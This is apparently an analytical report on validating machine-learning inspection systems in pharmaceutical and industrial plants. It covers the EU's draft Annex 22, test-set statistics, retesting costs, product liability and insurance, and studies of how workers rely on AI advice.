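The draft would apply to a camera system that checks vials of an injectable medicine for cracks and floating particles, because a missed defect could harm a patient. Under the draft, a use is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

A model in a critical use must be frozen. The plant may retrain it offline and test the new version, but a model that keeps learning while it inspects vials should not be used for critical tasks. The draft doesn't explain this limit, but it fits many plants' existing preference for frozen models, since a model that has changed is no longer the one that engineers tested.

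The model must also return identical output for identical input. An ordinary frozen vision model normally does, but it can also repeat the same mistake every time, so meeting this requirement doesn't show that the model is accurate.

Plants should not use generative AI, including large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, for critical decisions. They may use it for other work, such as drafting maintenance notes, if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

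Before testing begins, an expert in the process has to describe in writing the full range of inputs, including rare ones, and set the pass mark. The pass mark must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.

The test must use data that played no part in building the model. Developers should have no access to the test data, and anyone who may have seen it should train the same model only alongside a colleague who has not. A vial that appeared in the training photographs generally can't appear in the test, even in a new photograph. The plant must log how many times it has used the test data. The drafters discourage test data made with generative AI, even though it could supply pictures of rare defects.

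For each decision in the test, the system should record which features of the input contributed to it, for example as a heat map over the photograph. Someone reviews these features before approving the results. The review can expose a model that relies on the wrong evidence. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that a European drug maker used to rate the seriousness of production incidents. The tool had been trained on reports from a site that makes sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where reports rarely contain such words, it rated every incident medium or low, although some deserved a high rating. A record of the words behind each rating would probably have revealed the fault early. Heat maps are less informative, because they can show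 that a model used the right speck without showing why it classified the speck as harmless.

The system should also log the model's confidence, and the plant should consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence is very low. This helps only if the model is unsure about the vials it would get wrong. It may still be confident when a vial has a type of defect that was missing from the training pictures.

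Once the model is in use, the plant must decide whether to retest it after any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the objects it inspects. The plant must document that decision and justify any choice not to retest. It must also monitor the model's performance and inputs for drift.

A plant that buys its model needs the same documentation as one that builds its own. In a talk summarised by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*, Ib Alstrup, the Danish medicines inspector who leads the drafting, described what happened to a drug company that accepted a cloud supplier's assurances about a system used in clinical research. The supplier then refused to deal with auditors, and the dispute delayed a product's approval by four months.

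### How many defective parts a test needs

Under the draft, a test set must be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but the drafters give no number. The number follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model misses a share p of defective parts. If the specimens are independent of each other, the chance that the model catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. A plant that wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p needs enough specimens that a model with miss rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

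(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 10%, n is −2.996 ÷ −0.1054, or 28.4, which rounds up to 29 specimens. For a miss rate of 1%, n is 299. The last column below shows how many parts a plant must make, on average, to collect that many defective ones if one part in a thousand is defective.

| Miss rate to rule out | Defective specimens, no miss allowed | Defective specimens, one miss allowed | Parts made to collect the no-miss set |
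|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 29,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 3 million |

The 104 bad needles that Bosch's station caught without a miss therefore rule out a miss rate above about 2.8%.

To be likely to pass such a test, a model must be much better than the standard requires. A model that misses 0.5% of defects, half the permitted 1%, would catch all 299 specimens only 22% of the time. A model would need a true miss rate of about 0.035% to have a 90% chance of passing. If the test instead used 473 specimens and allowed one miss, the first model's chance would rise only to 32%.

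Developers will be tempted to keep trying new versions until one passes the validation test. Suppose ten versions each miss 1% of defects and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. An inspector can check for repeated attempts if the plant logs each use of the test data.

The draft also requires enough cases in each subgroup, such as each type of defect. If hairline cracks make up a tenth of all defects, a plant needs about 3 million vials to collect 299 of them.

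Finding the specimens is also expensive. Checking 299,000 parts at 60 cents each, the price of a recheck in the earlier inspection example, would cost about $179,000, nearly three times the $65,000 that the model saved in a year. The reject bin is a cheaper source, but it contains only defects that the old inspection caught, so a model that catches all of them may still miss the ones that people miss. Deliberately damaged parts have the same blind spot in a test as in training. 299 cracked vials from one bad batch are much weaker evidence than 299 from different batches, because the formula assumes that each specimen is an independent test.

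### Comparing a model with people nobody has measured

A plant can require a model to match the old process only if it knows how well the old process works. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace. When an inspector passes a cracked vial, the plant has no record of the miss unless a customer complains.

The plant can measure how often its inspectors miss defects by mixing vials with known defects in with good ones. If they miss 3 of 29 defective vials, the miss rate is about 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, so a model that misses 8% could be far better or far worse than the inspectors. If they miss 30 of 300, the interval narrows to between 7% and 14%. The plant therefore needs several hundred defective vials to test the inspectors, just as it does to test the model. Inspectors who know about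 the trial may look harder than usual, which would set the model's pass mark too high.

A manager may prefer not to know how many cracked vials inspectors miss. A trial showing that they miss a tenth would raise questions about vials the company has already sold.

Even with a good baseline, "at least as high" may be unclear. The model in the earlier inspection example raised the catch rate from 90% to 97% but rejected 2% of good parts instead of 0.5%. It passes if only missed defects count but fails if rejected good parts count too, even though it costs less overall. Under the draft, the plant chooses the measures according to the intended use. For a medicine, missed defects would presumably matter most.

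The drafters allow a plant to test a model less if it runs the model in advisory mode, where a person makes the decision. The plant must then monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and for a critical process the person may have to review every output. Bhandari thinks this oversight is the harder part of the arrangement and has evidence from the incident-rating tool. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. The fault became visible only when Bhandari's review compared several months of ratings by site. The company then required a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

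Drapeau suggests testing reviewers on particular failures, such as whether they can spot an invented reference under time pressure. That would be better evidence of a reviewer's skill than a certificate of attendance at an AI course. But testing adds cost, and a plant that pays people to check every output already saves little labour.

### The dispute over generative models

Most models on a production line classify images or predict numbers, so the draft's ban on generative AI would affect them little, though McGhee reports that it drew more comments than any other part of the draft. The ban matters more for paperwork such as incident reports, specifications and batch records.

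The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates medicines inspection in the EU, counted about 1,300 comments, according to its notes from a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). At that meeting, industry associations asked to be allowed to use LLMs in critical work under suitable controls, and regulators took no position. The drafting group had finished reviewing the comments by April, according to the conference report *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026).

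EMA then reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the questions for experts, including how to validate a model that adapts, how reliably safeguards can catch false output, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models whatever the safeguards. The first day was public, and EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations. The drafting group considered their contributions in private on the second day.

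Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU's inspectors' working group, described a possible new approach in an interview, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). He said the drafting group would decide whether the rules could depend on a model's effect on patients and products, and on how far a plant can reduce the risk, instead of on whether the model's output is deterministic.

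The annex is still a consultation draft, according to Bhandari's article of 4 November. The inspectors had planned to finish it by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. Drug makers planning a system now therefore have to guess whether the final text will keep the ban.

Alstrup argues for caution because LLMs give false answers confidently and tend to answer even when they lack the information. His group considered keeping the ban, requiring human review, or relying on technical safeguards. Human review can fail because people grow less vigilant when a system is usually right.

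Drapeau adds several technical difficulties with validating an LLM. A plant can't inspect the model's training data, so it can't prove that the model wasn't trained on its test cases. When the model is asked to explain an answer, the explanation it generates may not describe how it reached that answer. The probability it assigns to its words doesn't measure whether they are true. A supplier that hosts the model may also change it without telling the plant.

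Some critics of the ban compare AI with people. Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, asks whether regulators hold AI to the same standard as staff. Two inspectors may judge the same vial differently, and the rules deal with that through training, written procedures and named responsibility. Drapeau makes the same point about laboratory tests on living cells, whose results always vary. In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) argued that risk is a matter of degree and that a simple split between critical and non-critical uses is too crude.

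The critics are right that variable output is a poor reason for a ban. A plant can test a system whose output varies by running it many times, and a firm can often make an LLM give the same answer each time without making it more accurate. The test data problem also seems easier to solve than Drapeau suggests. A plant that runs a fixed version of a model can test it on incident reports written after that version was finished, a method the draft already accepts for other models.

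The comparison with people also has a weakness. A second inspector catches some of what the first misses because their mistakes partly differ, whereas copies of one model make the same mistakes on every line. Confident errors are therefore the strongest remaining argument for the ban, and its strength depends on how often a particular model makes them in a particular task.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 that sets out seven steps for a company to assess whether a model is credible for one defined use. The FDA still holds the company responsible for the result. In April 2026, Drapeau reports, it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

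These objections suggest that at least some large drug makers are willing to accept more risk than the drafters. ISPE asked for permission to use models that keep learning, for fewer instructions on separating test data, and for review of outputs only as far as the risk requires. A plant without a model that keeps learning may therefore be following the rule rather than its own preferences. But an industry association's request doesn't show that a plant manager would sign for the system. ISPE also warned that the drafters had not explained what "direct impact" means, and that companies might apply the rules too broadly to be safe.

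### Car parts, aircraft and machine safety

Car makers control inspection mainly through contracts with suppliers. Many use manuals from the Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American trade body. Its *Measurement Systems Analysis* (fourth edition, 2010) treats an inspector's verdict as a measurement that contains error. In the usual study, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times without knowing which part they are seeing, and the supplier compares their verdicts with the correct answers. The manual's guideline for an acceptable inspector is a miss rate of at most 2% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

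This kind of study doesn't suit a frozen model well. The model classifies the same photograph the same way all three times, so the repeats prove nothing unless staff remove the part, put it back and photograph it again. The sample is also small. If 20 of the 50 parts are defective and the model catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

Before regular deliveries start, the supplier also submits a file of evidence under the *Production Part Approval Process* (fourth edition, 2006). The parts used for this evidence normally come from a production run of at least 300 consecutive parts. At one defect per thousand parts, a run of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no defects. The supplier must tell the customer about a new inspection technique and have evidence that it gives results equivalent to the old one, a requirement much like the one in the draft rule for medicines.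 Both manuals predate the spread of learned models in factories and have no requirements on training data or drift, so a supplier has to persuade each customer separately.

Aircraft makers look for cracks with non-destructive testing, such as ultrasound and X-rays, which leaves the part intact. Large cracks are easier to find than small ones, so a single miss rate would mean little. The US defence department's handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A (2009) explains how to plot the probability of detection against crack size. Engineers then find the smallest crack size that the inspection detects at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. For pass-or-fail results, the handbook recommends at least 60 cracked specimens of various sizes. NASA has long accepted a simpler method, in which the inspection must find 29 out of 29 cracks of about the same size. This meets the same standard, by the calculation above.

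Aircraft engineers can accept a 10% miss rate at that size because they design the part to survive with a crack that large and schedule the next inspection before the crack becomes dangerous. Most car parts and vials get no second inspection. The curve also assumes that detection improves steadily with crack size, which may not be true of a learned model. The model might find small cracks of a familiar shape and miss a large one that looks unlike anything in its training data.

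The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. Like the drafters of the medicine rules, the agency limited this guidance to models that finish learning before they are used.

Machine safety rules cover devices that prevent injuries, such as a sensor that stops a robot when someone walks up to it. The main international standard, IEC 61508, grades the safety functions of these devices by how often they fail dangerously. At the second of its four levels, a function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for a single machine. Engineers instead rely on component failure data and careful review of the design and software. Such review is difficult for a learned model because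 nobody can read its parameters as logic. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at the second level and above.

In 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes: those that engineers can assess under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes uses by how much the model influences safety. A model is easiest to approve when it has no influence on safety because a conventional safety system overrides it. For example, a learned model may guide a robot arm while an ordinary light curtain stops the arm when someone reaches in. ISO and IEC have since begun a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn the report's ideas into requirements.

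The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a model that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers one that stays fixed after training, so a cautious machine builder may leave machine learning out of safety functions.

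### Why validated models rarely change

Change control makes a learned model more expensive to keep than to install if the factory around it changes often. In European Pharmaceutical Review, Adam Cross analysed what the medicine draft would mean for predictive maintenance. Replacing a centrifuge bearing may change the vibration data that the model receives, so the plant would have to formally evaluate whether the model is still valid, as it would after adding or recalibrating sensors. Cross also expects that plants would have to bring models already in use up to the new standard. His employer sells software for keeping records of such evaluations, so it benefits from a strict reading, but the draft's wording on change supports his point about bearings.

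Suppose that in the earlier inspection example the plant can reuse some stored specimens, so a full retest costs $60,000. As the factory drifts away from the training pictures, the model's errors cost $30,000 a year more for each year since the last update. If F is the cost of a retest, g is this yearly rise and the plant updates every T years, the average yearly cost is

F ÷ T + g × T ÷ 2

The total cost is lowest when the plant updates the model every T = √(2F ÷ g) years, which here is two years. That cost is $60,000 a year, nearly all of the model's $65,000 saving. If a retest cost $15,000, the plant would update every year at a total cost of $30,000 and keep more than half of the saving. The figures are illustrative, but they show that the cost of retesting can decide whether the model is worth installing, even if it passed its first test easily.

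The cost of retesting discourages small improvements most. In the same example, a new version that raised the catch rate from 97% to 98% would prevent ten escapes and save $20,000 a year, so it would take three years to recover the cost of its retest. The plant would have good reason to leave the known weakness in place. It might even put off fitting a better lamp, because a change in lighting could trigger a retest.

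Retests can also block a necessary update. The model retrained for smudged printing did worse on the original test pictures, so under a rule against any loss of performance, the plant would first have to show that those pictures no longer represent its production. Reusing old specimens also gradually makes the test less independent, because developers learn more in each round about which ones the model fails on.

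Plants can reduce these costs by leaving less of the system to machine learning. At Bosch's needle station, engineers can change a tolerance in the written rules without retraining the models that find the marks. They would still have to record the change and check its effect, but they could check it by applying the new rule to stored model outputs.

Regulators can also agree on the tests in advance. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on change plans for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, listing the updates it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. It can then make those updates without a new application. The 2025 draft for medicine factories contains no equivalent.

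## Who pays when a model fails: liability and insurance

A model that passes every validation test can still let a bad part through, stop a line or injure somebody. Who pays depends mainly on which of these happens, and much less on whether a person or a model made the mistake. A manager who rejects a model for fear of lawsuits may be worrying about a risk the plant already carries.

### A defective part reaches a buyer

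Suppose an injector needle with a hairline crack passes inspection, the injector leaks, and the engine catches fire and burns the driver. In the EU, a 1985 directive introduced strict liability for defective products, so the driver can claim from both the carmaker and the needle maker without showing that either was careless. The driver has to prove only the defect, the injury and the causal link between them.

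A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that careful inspection missed. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a reusable mineral-water bottle that had exploded because of a hairline crack and injured a child. The court held the bottler liable even if its inspection could not have found the crack, because the danger of cracked bottles was well known. A plant that relies on human inspectors therefore already pays for the defects they miss, and it would be liable for a model's misses in the same way. In the earlier inspection example, the model cuts escapes from 100 a year to 30, so it should also cut injury claims for as long as it works as tested.

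The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 rules for products that first go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from the original "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither set of rules.

Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and until it does, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a company. The German parliament passed its law in October (coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

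The directive compensates only people, not companies, and it covers only some kinds of property. In the needle example, it would cover the driver's burns and a private garage that burned down with the car, but not the car, because the carmaker built the faulty part into it. If the fire spread to a plumber's van next door, the plumber could claim for the van only if it was also used privately, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The directive also ends the old rule that victims bear the first €500 of property damage.

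A recall can cost far more than the injuries, and contracts mostly determine who pays for it. In the Chevrolet Bolt recall, for example, the battery supplier covered nearly all of General Motors' charges.

### The line stops or good parts go to scrap

If an inspection model starts rejecting 10% of good parts instead of 2%, and the plant takes a week to notice, the mistake costs about $7,700 at a million parts a year and $5 a part. Most plants would absorb that loss. A false alarm that halts a whole line may cost much more.

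In either case the plant can't use the European Union directive against the software supplier, however bad the software was. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property, does not trigger liability. The directive also doesn't cover the loss of data that had any professional use.

Insurance often doesn't cover the output lost when a model stops a healthy line, because a typical business interruption policy pays only after physical damage, such as a fire.

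The plant's remaining option is to claim under its contract with the supplier or under national negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including claims by businesses, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

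### A worker is hurt

Suppose a robot arm guided by a learned model strikes a technician. In the United States and countries such as Germany, the employer's accident insurance pays the medical bills and part of the wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker usually gives up the right to sue the employer. In Britain, an injured worker can also sue the employer for negligence.

The technician can still claim from the robot's manufacturer, because the European Union directive covers injuries at work as well as at home. If the accident insurer has already paid, it may take over the technician's claim. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming the robot's learning, because courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. Blaming the technician for a lapse of attention may also fail, because the directive's preamble lists inattention by a machine's user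 as an example of foreseeable misuse, which the manufacturer should have designed for.

An employer can legally become the manufacturer of a machine its workers use. This happens when a company builds a machine for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's machine and puts it back into service, for example by adding a learned model that lets an old robot work closer to people. National rules that protect employers from their workers' lawsuits could then conflict with the directive, which forbids national law from excluding a manufacturer's liability to a victim. Until courts decide which prevails, a cautious company has a reason to buy a complete robot cell from a supplier instead of modifying its own.

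### New duties for machines and safety components

If a product does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question, a court will presume it was defective. Machine builders therefore need to know which rules apply and when.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | The Product Liability Directive, for products new to the market from this day |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive |
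| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for AI in other regulated products, and equivalent duties for AI in machinery |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires an outside assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning. The AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for the same devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, removed most of that overlap. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

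EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, lists an anti-collision system and a camera that detects people as examples of the devices affected. A manufacturer should in principle need only one assessment for such a device, but EUROGIP notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. A builder designing a learned safety function today has a reason to wait because it doesn't know the final requirements.

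Most inspection models should fall outside these duties. The 2026 amendments define a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes AI used only for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A model that looks for cosmetic scratches is clearly outside the definition. A model that checks brake discs for cracks is a harder case, although it is not part of the brake.

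### What a model changes: evidence

Under the new directive, a claimant who has made a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

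The presumptions matter more for the robot arm than for a cracked needle. An expert with a microscope can find the crack, but nobody can tell from the model's parameters why the arm moved oddly.

An inspection model also leaves far better records than a human inspector. Bosch's station takes 36 pictures of every needle. If the plant can match the pictures to a particular needle, they might show that it had no crack when it left the factory, which is a valid defence, or that the model passed an obvious crack. Evidence of a missed crack changes little for the driver under strict liability, but it could support a separate negligence claim or convince the carmaker that the whole batch is suspect.

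Victims can generally start a claim up to ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A plant that makes a million needles a year and takes 36 one-megabyte pictures of each needle would need about 360 terabytes to store ten years of pictures.

### What a model changes: recourse against the supplier

The directive treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer, even if customers use the software over the internet. This helps the robot arm's manufacturer because the model is a component of the robot, so the software supplier is also liable. Whichever of them compensates the technician can seek a contribution from the other.

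The needle maker's position is weaker because the inspection model is used in the factory and is not a component of the needle. The driver could argue that the inspection software is a defective product, since courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. But the crack came from the steel or the grinder, and no court has yet decided such a case under the new rules. The needle maker will probably have to rely on its contract with the software supplier.

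Some manufacturers cannot recover their losses from a software supplier. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, so a plant that builds its own inspection system from such software bears the whole loss. A manufacturer that builds a small software company's product into its own may also agree in advance to waive its claim against that company. Without such a waiver, a start-up might not dare to sell to a carmaker.

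Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost production. Contracts for newer kinds of AI can be just as one-sided. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. Such limits bind only the companies that agree to them, so they can't reduce what a victim receives. German courts may also strike out a limit in a supplier's standard terms, even in a contract between two companies.

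Even a low limit on what the supplier pays could change a cautious owner's decision. In the earlier example, a year of unnoticed drift cost the plant an extra $740,000. At a 5% chance of such a year, the owner with only one plant valued the model's uncertain income at about $755,000 a year, less than the steady $775,000 from the old inspection. Suppose the supplier promises to pay up to $100,000 after such a year and charges $5,000 a year, the average cost of keeping that promise. The owner is left with $835,000 in a good year and $195,000 in a bad one. The certainty equivalent is 835,000^0.95 × 195,000^0.05, or about $776,000, so the owner now installs the model. The payment covers less than 14% of the loss, but it changes the decision because it comes in a year when the owner has little left.

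Real suppliers rarely make this promise. They can argue that the model worked as promised on the steel it was tested on, and that the plant changed the steel.

Liability also affects whether suppliers keep improving their models. A manufacturer that can still update a product remains responsible for injuries caused by a faulty update or by the lack of a safety update. It can reduce this exposure by selling a model that it cannot update, but a court might then find the product unsafe because nobody can correct it. For models inside machines, this liability adds to the pressure from change control to leave them unchanged.

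### The same losses in the United States

Most American states also hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a part that leaves the factory with a flaw, however careful the manufacturer was. They protect business property more than the European directive does, because a company can usually recover for damage to its other property, though not for lost profit alone. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead, but that decision doesn't bind other courts.

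American law is also more lenient toward suppliers of parts. *Punishing Robots* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) explains that a component supplier is generally not liable unless the component itself was defective or the way it was built into the product caused the harm.

General Motors paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over ignition switches linked to 124 deaths. Juries can also award punitive damages if a company knowingly ignored a danger. A log showing that the number of defective needles passing inspection had risen for months while nobody acted would hurt a needle maker in court, so a plant that starts monitoring its model also needs someone with the authority to respond.

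### What insurers will cover

An ordinary product liability policy pays when a defective part injures someone or damages their property, usually regardless of how the plant inspected the part. It normally excludes recall costs, which need separate cover.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to approve policies that excluded AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for generative AI, meaning systems that create content or responses. The drafters probably did not have in mind a model that labels a needle "bad", but the exclusions could affect a plant that uses a language model to write its inspection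 reports.

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

Some insurers also sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. This cover suits a risk-averse plant, but its price depends on how well the insurer can estimate the chance of failure.

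In the inspection example, insurance against drift must cost less than the $65,000 a year the model saves. At a 5% chance of a bad year, a fair premium is $37,000. With another 30% for the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is about $48,000, and the plant should buy both the model and the insurance. If the insurer fears the chance is 10%, the same calculation gives a premium of about $96,000, and the plant should buy neither.

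An inspection model is also hard to insure because a rise in missed defects is hard to notice. A policy that pays out when the miss rate exceeds 3% would depend on regular rechecks. The insurer has reason to demand them, since a plant with full cover might otherwise monitor the model less carefully.

### Does liability deter adoption?

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why liability might either discourage or encourage a new technology. A firm's expected profit from a technology is b − r × H, where b is the profit before liability, r the probability that the product injures someone, and H the expected cost of liability after an injury. H is above zero even for a fully insured firm, because lawsuits take up employees' time and damage reputations. The firm's effort to develop a new technology (N) to replace the old one (O) is

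(b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N) × H

A higher H therefore encourages a technology that is safer than the old one and discourages a riskier one.

In the inspection example, stricter liability can affect two firms in opposite ways. Suppose the chance of unnoticed drift is 10%, so that the model misses 67 bad parts a year on average, compared with 100 for the old inspection. If each missed part costs $2,000, the model costs about $234,000 a year and the old inspection $225,000, so a risk-neutral plant rejects the model. If stricter liability raises the cost of a missed part to $2,500, the model costs about $267,000 and the old inspection $275,000, so the same plant adopts it. But a year of drift would now cost $1.1 million, more than the single-plant owner earns, which gives that owner even more reason to reject the model.

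Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore of large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. In the study, firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. But the link came mainly from research on products rather than production processes, so it may not extend to factory inspection.

Doctors' liability is a closer comparison, since doctors, like manufacturers, can buy equipment that helps them avoid mistakes. When American states limited some of the damages injured patients could win, patenting of medical devices fell by 15% on average. Galasso and Luo attribute this to weaker demand from doctors for devices that would reduce their risk. By the same logic, a manufacturer that pays for every defect that reaches a customer has a reason to buy better inspection.

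The clearest evidence that liability can hold back innovation comes from suppliers. Numerous lawsuits bankrupted Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, in 1990, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its revenue from these implants was a few thousand dollars. In a 1993 letter to customers, DuPont cited the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers, and many suppliers left the market.

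*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding the types of implant involved in the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American firms also fell behind foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, so a general loss of interest in implants is unlikely to explain the drop. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from most liability for implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

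A company that sells one AI model to many industries may be in a similar position to DuPont. If it earns little from factories and can't predict what a failure there would cost, it may forbid customers to use the model for safety functions. A plant might then have to reject a learned safety system even if its managers would accept the risk. Galasso and Luo suggest that this problem is most likely where harm is hard to predict and the firms using the input are small and could go bankrupt, leaving the large supplier to be sued.

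Product liability lawsuits seem to reduce a manufacturer's new product launches only temporarily, and only in the category concerned. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which typically lasted about seven years, the firms being sued launched about 40% fewer new products in that category. Launches recovered soon after the lawsuit ended, and the later products had fewer and less severe safety problems. Launches in other categories and patenting did not decline.

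According to the preamble to the European directive, the reform will instead encourage the use of AI by giving businesses more legal certainty. The American evidence only partly supports this claim. Innovation did better after the 1998 exemption, and also after a 2008 Supreme Court decision that shielded some approved devices from lawsuits. But both changes reduced liability as well as clarifying it, whereas the European directive clarifies liability partly by extending it.

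Most of these studies concern medical products, and none looks at factories that buy inspection systems, so their evidence is indirect. Under the law, liability to customers seems a poor reason for a plant to refuse a model that misses fewer defects than its inspectors do. Liability is a better reason to refuse a learned safety function, because the rules are unfinished and a mistake can injure a worker. For inspection, the plant's main new problem is that it pays for the model's mistakes while the supplier has promised very little.

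A buyer can gauge a supplier's confidence by asking it to cover the full $740,000. If the chance of a year of unnoticed drift really is 5%, this promise would cost the supplier $37,000 a year on average. A supplier that refuses to make it for twice that amount may doubt its own accuracy figures, or doubt that the plant would tell it about a change of steel.

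## Experiments on whether workers trust and follow the system

Advisory mode, like any validation rule that requires a person to review a model's output, works only if that person uses the advice well. A worker can ignore the model when it is right (under-reliance) or follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance).

For a decision with two options, such as passing or rejecting a part, the share of correct decisions is

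a × F + (1 − a) × O

where a is the share of parts on which the model is right, F the share of its right predictions that the worker follows, and O the share of its wrong ones that the worker overrules. The worker improves on the model only if (1 − a) × O is greater than a × (1 − F). Suppose the model is right on 97.5% of parts. A worker who catches every one of its mistakes still does harm by overruling more than about 2.6% of its correct predictions. If the model is right on 99.8% of parts, the limit is 0.2%. A more accurate model therefore leaves less room for mistaken overrides, although one escape that the worker waves through can cost more than hundreds of false rejects.

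### Siemens workers with and without heat maps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, which recruited an entire shift at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in summer 2021. Of the 56 people who took part, six ran out of time and two approved every product. Excluding them left 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. Each participant had up to 35 minutes to judge photographs of the same 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective.

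An AI gave every board a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. They then randomly chose some workers to see a heat map as well, which highlighted the place where the AI suspected a fault. The published percentages imply these average numbers of mistakes:

| Who decides | Defective boards passed, of 28 | Good boards rejected, of 172 |
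|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| A worker who sees the score | about 5 | about 8 |
| A worker who sees the score and heat map | about 2 | about 1 |

Workers with only the score did much worse than the AI alone because they relied on it too little. The AI had correctly flagged at least four of the five defective boards they passed. They overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 1.4% for workers with heat maps. Both groups took about five seconds per board, so the heat maps did not slow workers down.

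The heat maps also helped workers catch the AI's mistakes. Workers who saw them overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those who saw only the score. But the AI was wrong on only five boards, and mistakes on other boards might have been harder to catch.

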